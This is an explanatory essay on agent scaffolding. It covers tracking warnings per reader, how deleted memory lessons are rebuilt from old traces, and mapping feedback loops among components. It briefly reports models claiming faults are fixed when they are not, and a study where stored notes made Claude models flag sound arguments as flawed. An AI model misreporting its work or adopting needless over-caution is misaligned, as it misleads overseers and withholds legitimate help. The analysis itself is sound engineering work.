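| Read | The warning was in the context of a call that this reader completed | The scaffold, when the reply arrives |
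| Acted on | The reader has finished responding, which may mean deciding to do nothing | The scaffold, from the result of the action or decision |
| Resolved | A fresh check shows that the fault has gone | The code that made the check |
| Expired | The time for acting has passed, and nobody has confirmed that the fault has gone | A clock |

The procedure runs as follows.

1. When a component writes a warning, store it with an identifier, the time of the original observation and an expiry time. Set its state to raised for every reader that needs it.
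2. Before calling a reader, select the warnings that are still raised for that reader and put them in its context.
3. When the reply arrives, change their state to read and note the time.
4. When the reader's action succeeds, or the reader decides that no action is needed, change the state to acted on.
5. If a warning stays at read for too long, return it to raised. After a fixed number of attempts, send it to a person.
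6. If a new check shows that the fault has gone, mark the warning resolved for all readers. If the expiry time passes first, mark it expired.

"Resolved" and "expired" need to be separate statuses, because an expired warning may describe a fault that still exists. If a serious warning expires before anyone acts on it, the scaffold should alert a person.

Recording a resolution saves the model from working it out again. In an experiment in *MoM* (2026), two reports gave different locations for the same object, and a later check settled the matter. A system that recorded the outcome once in its memory gave the right location 97.9% of the time afterwards. A system that kept only the raw reports did so 57.1% of the time, although it had usually detected the conflict.

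The read and acted-on states are recorded for each reader, while resolved and expired apply to the warning as a whole. If readers shared one read mark, the first reader would hide the warning from the others. In the billing example, the summariser runs before the planner, so a shared mark would leave the planner with only the summariser's version. Message queues, which hold messages until other programs collect them, support both arrangements. A work queue gives each message to one worker, which suits a fault that needs a single repair. Apache Kafka keeps the messages and records how far each group of readers has read, which suits warnings that several components need to see.

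The drawback of separate marks is that each reader can restate the warning. If each does so with probability 0.15, three readers produce an average of 0.45 new warnings and seven produce 1.05. A system with many readers can exceed the threshold of one new warning for each original even if every reader sees each warning only once.

Marked warnings should stay in the store even after they leave the context. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared several ways of updating an agent's memory, one of which rewrote old records in place. An agent using that method answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the answers. Removing handled warnings from the context is also risky. In Gumaan's trial, a small model repeated its failed actions more often when the scaffold deleted the record of them. A short statement of the current rule, such as "send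 orders in batches of 25", could keep the lesson in the context without repeating the warning.

### Marking before or after the action

If the planner crashes between acting on a warning and marking it as handled, the order of the two steps determines what goes wrong. If it marks the warning first, it treats the warning as handled after the restart and never responds to it. If it acts first, it receives the warning again and acts a second time. Engineers call the first at-most-once delivery and the second at-least-once delivery. Amazon's queue service, SQS, normally uses at-least-once delivery. It hides a message for a set time after a worker receives it, then shows it again unless the worker has deleted it.

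Repeating an action can do harm. For example, a planner that halves the batch size twice will send 12 orders at a time instead of 25. The designer can avoid this by making the action safe to repeat, such as by setting the size to 25 instead of halving it. The action can also carry the warning's identifier, so the billing client can reject a second request with the same identifier. If the setting and the mark that the warning was handled are in one database, a single transaction can save both or neither, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

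In an agent system, each repeated delivery also gives a component another chance to restate the warning. It therefore makes sense to mark minor notices as handled before acting on them, but to mark faults afterwards if they are serious enough that missing one would do more harm than handling it twice.

It is also harder to tell when a model has handled a warning. The scaffold has a record of the text it sent, but that doesn't prove the text affected the reply, and a model may report a fault as fixed when it isn't. Wherever possible, the scaffold should mark a warning as "acted on" based on the result of a tool call and ignore the model's report.

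### Events and continuing conditions

Some warnings report an event, and others a condition that may still be going on. "Order 481 timed out at 10:01" will always be true, and the agent needs to deal with it only once. "Billing is unreliable" can stop being true whether or not anyone has read it. The planner in the billing example turned the event into a condition when it logged that billing "may be unreliable", and later components repeated the condition without testing it.

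The basic alarm states in ANSI/ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms in industrial plants, record separately whether the condition is present and whether an operator has acknowledged the alarm.

| | Not acknowledged | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present | Unacknowledged alarm | Acknowledged alarm |
| Condition gone | Returned to normal, unacknowledged | Normal |

Acknowledging an alarm shows that an operator has seen it, but an ordinary alarm returns to normal only when the measured value does. The standard also lets an operator shelve an alarm, which suppresses it for a limited time. By these rules, the billing failure had already returned to normal when the watcher first ran at 10:05. Somebody should have looked at it once, but it was no reason to halve the batches.

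For a continuing condition, the scaffold should store the check instead of the conclusion. The record would contain what to measure, what counts as a fault, and the latest timestamped result. Code would repeat the measurement on a schedule and replace the old result, so warnings could not build up.

Letting the model decide when to check again is risky. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' judgments about whether an assistant should look something up again after various delays, in 76 situations ranging from stock prices to published regulations. The models agreed with people about as often as chance when they had no timestamps, and even with timestamps none reached 65% on a scale where chance is 50%. Prompting did little for most models, but training on the task showed more promise.

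Rechecking a condition adds load that could overload a service, as the billing example shows. Some conditions are also hard to test, such as whether a user is an impostor. When such a warning expires, the system should label it as needing verification, because neither repeating it nor dropping it would be justified.

### Why marks must follow provenance

Marks attached to message identifiers fail when a component rewords a handled warning. Suppose the planner has acted on line 3 of the billing log and the scaffold has marked that line as handled. The summariser's note still lists an active warning, and the planner's logged reason is still that billing may be unreliable, but neither text has a mark. When the watcher reads the planner's reason and writes line 7, the scaffold gives the new line its own identifier and the state "raised".

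The leak can be worked into the earlier calculation. Let *s* be the share of restatements that appear in unmarked text, such as summaries and logged reasons, which stays in view for eight cycles. The other restatements are proper warnings that the scaffold marks after one read. The loop gain is then

*R* = 0.15(1 − *s*) + 1.2*s*.

If every restatement escapes marking, the gain is 1.2, the same as with no marks. If half escape, the gain is about 0.68 and the loop dies out. With these figures, marking stops the growth as long as fewer than about 81% of restatements escape. If the chance of a restatement is 0.3 per cycle instead of 0.15, that limit drops to a third of restatements. Imperfect marking can therefore still be worthwhile, though the planner may still count the unmarked copies as new evidence.

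Comparing the wording won't reliably catch the copies, as Metales and colleagues found with reworded news articles. Contradictions are also hard to detect from wording. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words in stored memories identified only 18% of the sets that contained a conflict.

A better rule attaches the mark to the original observation. Each time a component writes a text, the scaffold records which observations it came from:

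sources(text) = the sources of everything the component used + any new observation it made.

A text then counts as new to a reader only if it has at least one source that the reader hasn't handled. In the billing log, lines 3, 4, 6 and 7 and both state notes lead back to line 1. Once the planner has handled line 1, none of the others would reach it as a new warning. If a second order really timed out at 10:12, a warning about it would have a new source and would reach the planner.

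It is hard to tell which inputs a component used. If a summariser reads 50 lines, the scaffold can list all 50 as sources, but then one unhandled line will make the whole summary look new. The model can instead name its sources, as in the town simulation, where the model cited the memories behind each general conclusion and the program stored links to them. However, a model can leave out a source or cite the wrong one. The rule would also hide useful conclusions drawn entirely from handled events, such as the discovery that three timeouts all happened during backups. A designer could let such conclusions through once, labelled as containing no new observation.

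Wang and colleagues tested a system that passes changes from a memory to the claims and decisions that depend on it. When new evidence replaces a memory, the system marks the memory as superseded, a claim that relied on it as "needs verification", and a decision based on that claim as "historical only". Everything else stays active. The system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

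The test is weaker evidence about the links than those scores suggest. Wang and colleagues supplied the links by hand, so the system didn't have to find them, which is the hardest part. When they stopped the system from passing changes along the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence regardless of the labels. A test with a larger memory store would be better.

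*LatticeMind* (2026), a shared memory for several agents, takes a similar approach. It marks competing claims about software as current, contested or superseded, and keeps the superseded ones. But marks can't help if an agent later rebuilds a deleted lesson from old, unmarked transcripts.

### What current tools do

LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents from connected steps, passes data between steps through channels, and LangChain's *Channels* describes several kinds. An EphemeralValue channel holds a value from one step and clears it after the next. A Topic channel can hold several values and empties after each step unless the developer sets it to accumulate them. A LastValue channel keeps its latest value, so a warning stored there could remain visible until a new value replaces it.

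Clearing a warning limits how long it stays visible, but doesn't show that anyone handled it. A component that doesn't run in the next step won't receive the warning, and if one that does run copies the text into the message history, the copy will remain. The closest feature to an acknowledgement is the consume() method, which tells a channel that a task reading from it has run. A channel can use this to prevent the value from being read again, but by default the method does nothing. An older version of LangChain's reference described it as marking the value as consumed. Other channels follow a fixed rule. For example, one in LangChain's *last_value* module clears its value after making it available.

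Claude Code has a flag to help prevent one kind of loop. Its users can write hooks, commands that run at set points in a session. A stop hook runs when Claude finishes responding and can make it continue, for example because the tests still fail. If the tests can never pass, the hook could keep Claude working forever. The flag, stop_hook_active, is passed to the hook and is true when Claude is already continuing because of a stop hook. The hook's author has to write the check for this flag and decide what the hook does when it is true.

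The flag doesn't identify which fault caused the earlier continuation, so a hook that always lets Claude stop when the flag is true will miss a second, different fault. Claude Code also ends the turn if stop hooks try to extend it more than eight times in a row, but the count resets whenever Claude calls a tool. An agent that edits a file and reruns a test that can't pass each time would never reach the limit, so the hook's author still needs to check the flag or read the transcript.

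Another hook in Claude Code comes closer to keeping a separate mark for each reader. It can add text to a subagent's context when the subagent starts or resumes. If the hook runs again, Claude Code adds the text only if the earlier copy is no longer in the subagent's context, for instance because compaction discarded it. This works well for standing instructions, but a warning added this way would come back after every compaction, even if the subagent had already dealt with it.

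Vstorm's *LimitWarnerProcessor* describes a tool for pydantic-ai, a Python library for building agents, that warns an agent when it is running out of requests, context space or tokens. The tool treats a shortage as a continuing condition, so on each turn it removes the warnings it added earlier, measures usage again and adds a new warning only if one is needed. By default, it starts warning at 70% of a limit, so an agent allowed 40 requests gets its first warning after 28.

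The first warnings are marked URGENT and contain an instruction to finish efficiently. Later ones can become CRITICAL, with an instruction to finish immediately. This happens to a warning about requests when three or fewer remain, and to a warning about context space or total tokens when usage reaches the limit. The severity depends only on the measurements, so earlier warnings can't make later ones more severe. If compaction frees enough context space, the warning about space disappears. Warnings about requests and total tokens return every turn, because those totals can only rise.

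Vstorm advises developers to run the limit warner after any summariser, so that it measures the shortened history. In that order, however, the summariser could read the previous turn's warning before the limit warner removes it, and write "context nearly full" into its summary. The limit warner removes only warnings it generated, so those words would stay in the summary after the context had shrunk.

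## How stored lessons reproduce their errors after deletion

A lesson here means any rule, summary or skill that a model infers from traces of past runs. A developer who finds a harmful lesson in an agent's memory will usually delete it. But if the agent has already acted on the lesson, records of those actions remain in memory, and the agent may infer the same lesson from them again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

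### How a rule outlives its deletion

A stored rule reproduces its error in three steps. First, the rule enters the context of a run and influences what the agent does. Second, the scaffold saves the trace of that run. Third, a model later reads the trace for lessons and writes a new rule that contains the same error. The old rule doesn't have to be in the model's context during this third step, whereas in ordinary reuse the agent retrieves the faulty rule and follows it again.

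Suppose the billing agent also keeps lessons between sessions. Its memory, again invented, might look like this.

| Item | Content | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Trace A | A batch of 50 orders times out once | A run with no stored rules |
| Rule 1 | "Do not send more than 10 orders at once, because large batches time out" | Trace A |
| Trace B | 100 orders go out in batches of 10, and all succeed | A run that followed rule 1 |
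| Trace C | 60 orders go out in batches of 10, and all succeed | A run that followed rule 1 |
| Rule 2 | "Use batches of 10, as in every successful run" | Traces B and C |

In the provenance graph, each arrow leads from a text to what came from it:

Trace A → Rule 1 → Traces B and C → Rule 2

If a developer deletes rule 1, the agent still has rule 2 and all three traces. If the developer deletes both rules, the agent can still write a third rule from traces B and C, or write rule 1 again from trace A.

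Wang and colleagues state that, in general, deleting only a faulty lesson leaves the stored lessons that descend from it and the traces unchanged. This follows from what deletion means, so it doesn't show that the leftovers do any harm. Someone can delete the descendants too, and the agent may never retrieve the old traces.

An over-cautious rule is especially hard to get rid of because following it doesn't produce the failures that a rule recommending a harmful action would. Traces B and C are accurate, but the agent never tried a larger batch in either run, so they contain no evidence that one would work. Similarly, an agent that stops using a broken tool won't find out when the tool works again. Rule 2 also looks better supported than rule 1, since it rests on two successful runs and no longer mentions the single timeout.

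Rules like rule 1 often begin with a wrong diagnosis. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, point out that a trace usually has a single label, success or failure, so a model has to guess which of the trace's many actions mattered. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) examined 24 summaries that agents wrote after reaching a dead end in a visual puzzle. In every summary, the agent blamed poor execution or missing observations, such as a click that didn't register, instead of the real cause, which was that the free holes had run out. When the agents tried again, 79% of the attempts ended in exactly the same dead end.

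Recent models can also turn a reasonable request into an over-cautious rule. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told Claude models about a setback caused by feedback that had let errors through, and the models wrote notes for later sessions. Most of the notes contained a general rule for judging the user's work. With these notes in context, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, and Fable 5 did so in 54%, up from at most 4%. The experiment shows that a stored lesson can change behaviour, but it did not test whether that behaviour leads to a new lesson.

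### Exposure, generation and admission

Wang and colleagues distinguish three probabilities that apply each time a model tries to write a new lesson. All three depend on which lessons are "flagged", meaning that a fixed test has marked them as probably harmful.

- Exposure, *q*, is the probability that the model reads at least one trace from a run that had a flagged lesson in its context.
- Generation, *α*, is the probability that the new lesson is itself flagged, given that exposure.
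- Admission, *η*, is the probability that the system stores the new lesson, given that it is flagged and that the exposure occurred.

The probability that all three happen is *qαη*. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it is 0.18 per attempt. A designer can lower any of the three factors. Keeping exposed traces away from the model that writes lessons makes *q* zero, and a filter that rejects every flagged lesson makes *η* zero.

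Wang and colleagues warn that *α* is neither a causal effect nor a growth factor. If 40% of all new lessons are flagged whether or not the model read an exposed trace, *α* is 0.4 but exposure has no effect. *α* also doesn't work like loop gain, because it is a probability, which can't exceed 1, and it describes a single attempt to write a lesson. One faulty rule might shape traces that feed a hundred later attempts or none, so an *α* of 0.4 is compatible with growth or decline.

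### Writing guidance for one task and discarding it

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Anti-Persistence, that stores traces and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the system either shows the agent relevant traces or has a model use them to write one of three kinds of guidance: useful action patterns, a broader strategy, or mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these four options based on how each performed on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried and a small penalty for those that need an extra model call. It discards any guidance after the task.

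This removes direct reuse but leaves part of the cycle in place. Guidance to use small batches would still lead the billing agent to produce traces full of small batches, and the next round of guidance could repeat the advice.

The experimenters tested the design with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on the benchmarks ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (science experiments described in text). Each system went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the experimenters froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. The table gives average success after the last round across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

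| What the agent used | Mean success |
|---|---|
| No memory (the plain agent, ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Stored lessons and traces | 49.3% |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 52.9% |
| Stored traces | 53.5% |
| Stored traces, with guidance for one task (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence had the best result in seven of the nine combinations. It also averaged the fewest model calls per task among the four systems that stored traces, lessons or both. Adding lessons to traces lowered the average result by about four points, although the two together did best for Gemma on ScienceWorld.

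The table doesn't isolate the effect of discarding guidance, because Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its traces. A closer comparison used guidance in both versions but varied whether the system discarded it afterwards or stored it for later retrieval. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, success was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with storage, a difference of 28.0 points. The plain agent solved 29.3%, slightly more than the version that stored guidance. Discarding also gained 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout on WebShop, and for Qwen3-Coder-Next it gained 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

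These results are good evidence that storing guidance did harm in this system, but they are not good evidence that reproduced errors caused the harm. The agent may have followed poor lessons it retrieved, or the lessons may have taken up space that traces could have used. To test whether errors were reproduced, an experimenter would have to delete the faulty lessons partway through and count how often new lessons repeated their errors.

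A further test varied how quickly the system discounted old outcomes when choosing among the four options. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the results were as follows.

| Weight kept per newer log entry | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 88.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.998 | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.990 | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.980 | 90.0% | 48.7% |

At the best setting, an outcome loses half its weight only after about 346 newer entries. The worst setting discounts faster than that, but an even faster discount did better, so a simple balance between old and new evidence doesn't easily explain the results. The discount never applied to the traces themselves, so this test doesn't show whether an agent should give less weight to old traces or old warnings.

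### Whether faulty rules have faulty descendants

Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction more directly by recording which stored lessons were in the context when the agent produced each trace. They flagged a lesson if the agent had retrieved it in at least three test runs and the success rate was at least five percentage points lower in runs with it than in runs without it. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than lessons without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

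Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but difficult tasks could too. A lesson that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look harmful because hard tasks fail more often. New lessons drawn from those tasks will tend to be retrieved for similar ones, so parent and descendant can both be flagged without either doing harm. A lesson drawn from many traces also has more ancestors, so at least one is more likely to be flagged. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes and didn't check the totals against the original logs. They present the audit as showing only an association.

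*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that old lessons affect new ones. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The experimenters kept the puzzles and their order the same and let the model add lessons but not edit old ones. Later accuracy was 50.0% when the model could see its earlier lessons while writing new ones, and 70.0% when it couldn't. Accuracy was 76.6% when the raw traces were kept and no lessons were written.

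Here, the model read the old lessons directly when it wrote new ones. In error reproduction, as Wang describes it, old lessons influence new ones indirectly, through the agent's actions and the traces they leave. Hiding old lessons from the model that writes new ones would block the direct influence but not the indirect one.

### Traces can carry errors without any rules

Storing raw traces instead of lessons doesn't by itself prevent errors from recurring. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that stored past tasks and their answers without drawing lessons from them. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer usually resembled the stored answer, a tendency the researchers call experience-following. If the stored answer was wrong, the agent often repeated the error, and storing the new answer could spread it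 to later tasks.

They tested three agents: one answered questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for adding answers to memory.

| Answers added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
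| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those approved by a model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues replaced the wrong answers in the driving agent's retrieved examples with correct ones and changed nothing else. The agent immediately did better. When it stored every answer, or every answer a model approved, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions grew as it did more tasks. This comparison shows that the stored errors caused the harm, which Wang and colleagues couldn't establish with their provenance audit.

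Filtering by success helps when the error causes failures, but it wouldn't stop an over-cautious rule. In the billing example, traces B and C would pass any check of whether the orders went through. The filter would also have to test whether the small batches were necessary, which can't be determined from those traces.

Experience that was once correct can also become harmful. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a tool, then changed the tool without announcing it. In one case, they renamed a calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool's definition but still used the old one, so the calendar saved an event with no participants. In tests where the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience.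 Deleting the old record would help here, but someone would first have to know that the tool had changed.

### What deletion can achieve

Deletion sometimes works well. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that had wrongly noted that it had to throw towers into place. Erasing every mention of this belief from its memory file made its towers significantly taller. In the ARC-AGI experiment, letting GPT-5.4 delete lessons as well as add them raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0%.

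The benefit of deleting records depends on how their results are judged. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results over several uses. When they checked results against known answers, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model could remove useful records by mistake. Agents in real use rarely have known answers to check against.

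Giving a strong model full control of its memory isn't a complete solution either. Zhang and colleagues let four coding agents inspect, revise and delete their own lessons. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and had fallen to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to a peak of 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

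Copies also survive in places where the person deleting doesn't look, as when the calligraphy business emptied one file of old entries while another filled up. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 memories that a model had written from 2,795 turns of conversation, and some of those memories could repeat details from older ones. It also found that one version of Mem0 wrote the text of a deleted memory into a history table. That copy affects later runs only if something reads the table.

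*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats deletion as a cascade. The system follows recorded links from the deleted item to everything derived from it, withdraws all of it, and restores only the items it can rebuild and check. Six memory systems without this step left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. With complete links, the cascade left none, as its design guarantees. When the experimenters removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, because one missing link can prevent the system from finding everything beyond it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that ordinary summaries often destroy the links such a cascade needs.

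A complete cascade can remove too much. In the billing example, a cascade from rule 1 would withdraw traces B and C, which accurately record 160 successful orders. After deletions, Zhao and colleagues' system could restore only 22.4% of the items it classified as repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. An alternative is to keep such traces and add a note that the agent was following a rule that has since been withdrawn. The note would give a model looking for lessons the reason every batch was small. Wang and colleagues recorded this information, but only for their own analysis.

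### When keeping a lesson pays

The results from Wang and colleagues also support keeping lessons. Reflexion, which stores an agent's written reflections on earlier attempts, beat the plain agent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 12 points on average. The system that kept only stored lessons did too, by about 8 points. A developer who must choose between stored lessons and no memory should probably keep the lessons. The argument for discarding them applies when the agent can go back to the traces.

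One of their smaller experiments measured how good and bad rules affect an agent when it first reads them. GPT-5.5 wrote a good and a bad version of each rule for 30 office and household tasks, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted the tasks. It solved 23% without rules, 40% with the good ones and 20% with the bad ones. On 30 tasks, that is about five more successes with good rules and one fewer with bad ones. Good rules helped more than bad ones hurt, which favours keeping rules, but the rules were fixed during the test, so bad rules could not lead to more bad rules.

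In another experiment, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new lesson before the agent stored it. On WebShop, this raised the success rate of the agent with stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the reviewed lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Review improved the stored lessons, but they were still worse than the guidance the agent could write for the task at hand. Neither experiment's results include a measure of how much they varied between runs.

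Lessons may keep more of their benefit if they stay linked to their traces. Lee and colleagues gave an agent a set of lessons and let it open the original traces when a lesson lacked detail, contradicted another or came from a failed run. Average success was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the traces also available. The agent's failure rate on tasks it could normally solve also fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. All the lessons came from runs without memory, and the system never updated them, so no lesson could influence the traces behind another. The absence of this feedback loop may partly explain why the lessons helped as much as they did.

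*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each lesson before storing it. The system temporarily applies the lesson to tasks where it should help, similar tasks where it might not apply, and tasks the agent already solves. It then stores, narrows or rejects the lesson. Only 3.6% of the lessons it stored turned out to be harmful. Such a test could narrow rule 1 to "use smaller batches while large ones are timing out". But the system needs a reliable way to check results, and it can only test rule 1 by sending a large batch, which the rule forbids. A developer would have to allow the large batch in a test environment or on orders that are safe to resend.

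## Mapping cycles from code and files

A warning can come back by a route its developer overlooked, just as a deleted rule can come back through old traces. A map of which components read and write each store shows all these routes. Developers can draw most of it from code and configuration files without running the agent. Software can do part of the mapping, but the most thoroughly tested tool checks for runs that never stop and would probably miss the loop in the billing example.

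### Listing readers and writers

The procedure has seven steps.

1. List every component. Include ordinary code that writes text a model may later read, such as a client that logs errors or a script that runs on a schedule.
2. List every store, including message histories, logs, summaries, memory files, queues and settings. Add any outside service whose replies depend on what the agent does.
3. For each component, record what it reads and what it writes. The code that builds its context shows the reads. The writes are whatever the scaffold does with the reply, plus anything the component's tools can change.
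4. Draw an arrow from each store to every component that reads it, and from each component to every store it writes.
5. Find the groups of nodes that lie on loops.
6. In each loop, mark every link as raising or lowering the signal, and count the lowering links.
7. Note any bound on the loop and exactly what it limits.

The list of stores should come from a search of the whole file tree, because a scan of the expected folders can miss the largest state file, as *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* reports. A model that can run shell commands can write to any file its user account can reach, so its row should include every file that other components read, even if the developer expects it to use only one.

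For the billing example, the first three steps give this table.

| Component | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Billing client | Orders, settings, replies from the billing service | Calls to the billing service, log |
| Watcher | Log | Log |
| Summariser | Log | State note |
| Planner | Log, state note | Log, settings |

The settings hold the batch size, the status check and the refund schedule. They belong in the table because the client can follow the planner's precautions only if the planner saves them somewhere. The same store appears in both columns of the watcher's row, which is already a problem.

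### Finding the loops

A strongly connected component (SCC) is a group of nodes, as large as possible, in which every node can reach every other by following arrows. ("Component" is the mathematical term here, not a part of the scaffold.) Every loop lies inside an SCC, so a node that forms an SCC by itself is on no loop unless it has an arrow to itself.

You can find a node's SCC by hand by following the arrows forwards from it and marking every node you reach, then doing the same backwards from it with a second mark. The SCC consists of the starting node and every node with both marks.

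In the billing example, the forward search from the log reaches the watcher, summariser, state note, planner, settings, billing client and billing service. The backward search reaches the same nodes and also the list of orders. Nothing in the system writes to that list, so it falls outside the SCC, but everything else belongs to a single SCC with six loops:

- log → watcher → log
- log → planner → log
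- log → summariser → state note → planner → log
- log → planner → settings → billing client → log
- log → summariser → state note → planner → settings → billing client → log
- billing client → billing service → billing client

The last of these is the client's ordinary retry loop.

Listing every loop soon becomes impractical. Ten agents that all read one another's messages form 1,112,073 different loops. Finding the SCCs takes time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, so it makes sense to find them first and then examine the shortest loops inside them.

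On this map the log is a single node, which suggests that every reader gets every writer's lines. Splitting the log by writer makes the map more exact. Suppose the developer changes the watcher so that it skips its own warnings. The original map stays the same, because the watcher still reads and writes the log. If warnings and the planner's logged reasons have separate nodes, the arrow from warnings to the watcher disappears, but a longer loop remains:

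warnings → planner → logged reasons → watcher → warnings

Under the example's rules, each warning would still lead to one precaution, one logged reason and one new warning. The number of warnings would stop growing, but the loop would never end.

### Signs on the links

To tell a reinforcing loop from a balancing one, you can follow a signal, such as the number of active warnings, and list the quantities it passes through around the loop. You then mark each link + if an increase in one quantity makes the next higher than it would otherwise have been, and − if it makes the next lower.

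*The Young Adult Sleep model*, a study of young people's mental health that uses such diagrams, gives the rule for reading them. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of − links, and reinforcing if it has an even number or none. The rule works because each − link reverses the direction of a change, so a second one restores it.

| Loop in the billing example | Number of − links | Type |
|---|---|---|
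| warnings (+) → repeated warnings (+) → warnings | 0 | Reinforcing |
| warnings (+) → precautions (+) → logged reasons (+) → warnings | 0 | Reinforcing |
| warnings (−) → batch size (+) → timeouts from large batches (+) → warnings | 1 | Balancing |
| warnings (−) → batch size (−) → number of calls (+) → timeouts from overload (+) → warnings | 2 | Reinforcing |

Each sign applies to the arrow that follows it. The designer intended the balancing loop, in which smaller batches put less strain on each call. But smaller batches also mean more calls, so the same precaution is also part of a reinforcing loop. The signs don't show which effect is larger or whether a reinforcing loop will grow, since growth requires a loop gain above 1.

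Some links change sign with conditions. *Applying systems thinking to unravel the mechanisms underlying orthostatic hypotension*, a study of falls linked to low blood pressure on standing, marks such links "+/−". For example, the effect of blood pressure on the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat can change when the pressure gets too high. A link through a summariser might need the same mark. The summariser copies each warning into the note when there are only a few, but it may run out of room and merge them when there are many, so that more warnings in the log produce fewer in the note. The developer should then work out the loop's type under both conditions.

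Looking for missing links also helps. Successful batches should lower the alarm, but the watcher doesn't report them and the summariser leaves them out as routine. The map has no arrow from success to fewer warnings, so the system has no balancing loop through which successes could end the alarm.

### Writing a context as a function of time

The "reads" column can be made much more exact. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026), in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, propose a notation called the Agentic Context Description Language (ACDL). It describes a context as a function of the current time step, listing the pieces of text that go into the context at that step and the order they appear in. A piece can be fixed text, the result of a named function, or a value with one of three prefixes:

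- **env** for something observed outside the system, such as a user's message
- **sys** for state that the system keeps, such as its memory or settings
- **resp** for an earlier model response, used unchanged

If each ten-minute cycle counts as one step, the watcher's context looks like this:

```
Watcher[@T]: {
  N: {
    WATCHER_RULES
    If @T > 1 {
      resp.watcher_warnings[@T-1]
      resp.planner_reasons[@T-1]
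    }
    env.billing_results[@T]
  }
}
```

@T is the current step and @T-1 is the previous one. N means the context is a single block of text, not a series of chat messages. Words in capitals stand for fixed text, here the watcher's instructions. At 10:15 the current step is 2, so the context contains the warning from 10:05, the planner's reason from 10:06 and the accepted batch from 10:09.

The Watcher context includes the watcher's own warnings from the previous step, so the re-entry is now visible. Tracing the next line also requires looking up the planner's context. The planner runs after the watcher in each step, so the description of its context would include resp.watcher_warnings[@T]. The watcher's warnings therefore reach the planner in one step and return to the watcher through the planner's reasons in the next. The indices also show that one trip around the loop takes one step,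 or ten minutes.

When calls have time indices, every arrow leads from an earlier call to a later one, so the graph has no loops. The loop appears only when all the watcher's calls become one node and all the planner's calls become another. A developer looking for strongly connected components (SCCs) should therefore drop the indices first and use them later to work out delays.

The same context could also be written in valid ACDL with one item, sys.recent_log[@T], in place of the three log items, but this would hide the loop. Peleg Pelc and colleagues designed the notation to leave out how a system produces its state, so the developer must map the writes separately. To do this, the developer finds what writes each sys item and replaces the item with its sources, repeating this until only env items, resp items and fixed text remain.

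In the paper's descriptions of the assistant OpenClaw and the coding agent OpenCode, the summary of earlier conversation has the sys prefix, although a model normally writes such summaries. In its description of Gemini Plays Pokémon, the critic is a function that receives the system's history, which a comment describes as an action history of some sort. But according to Google's report, the critic reads the same context as the player. Someone looking only at the ACDL version could miss how false goals and summaries reach the critic.

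ACDL also makes it easy to specify which earlier text an experiment removes. Peleg Pelc and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare seven arrangements of one agent's context. Success ranged from 72.8% to 77.5% on reasoning tasks and from 48.5% to 54.4% on coding tasks. Removing the model's past reasoning from its history lowered its success on reasoning tasks but slightly raised it on coding tasks. The differences are small, and stronger models were mostly unaffected on these short tasks, so we can infer little about long runs.

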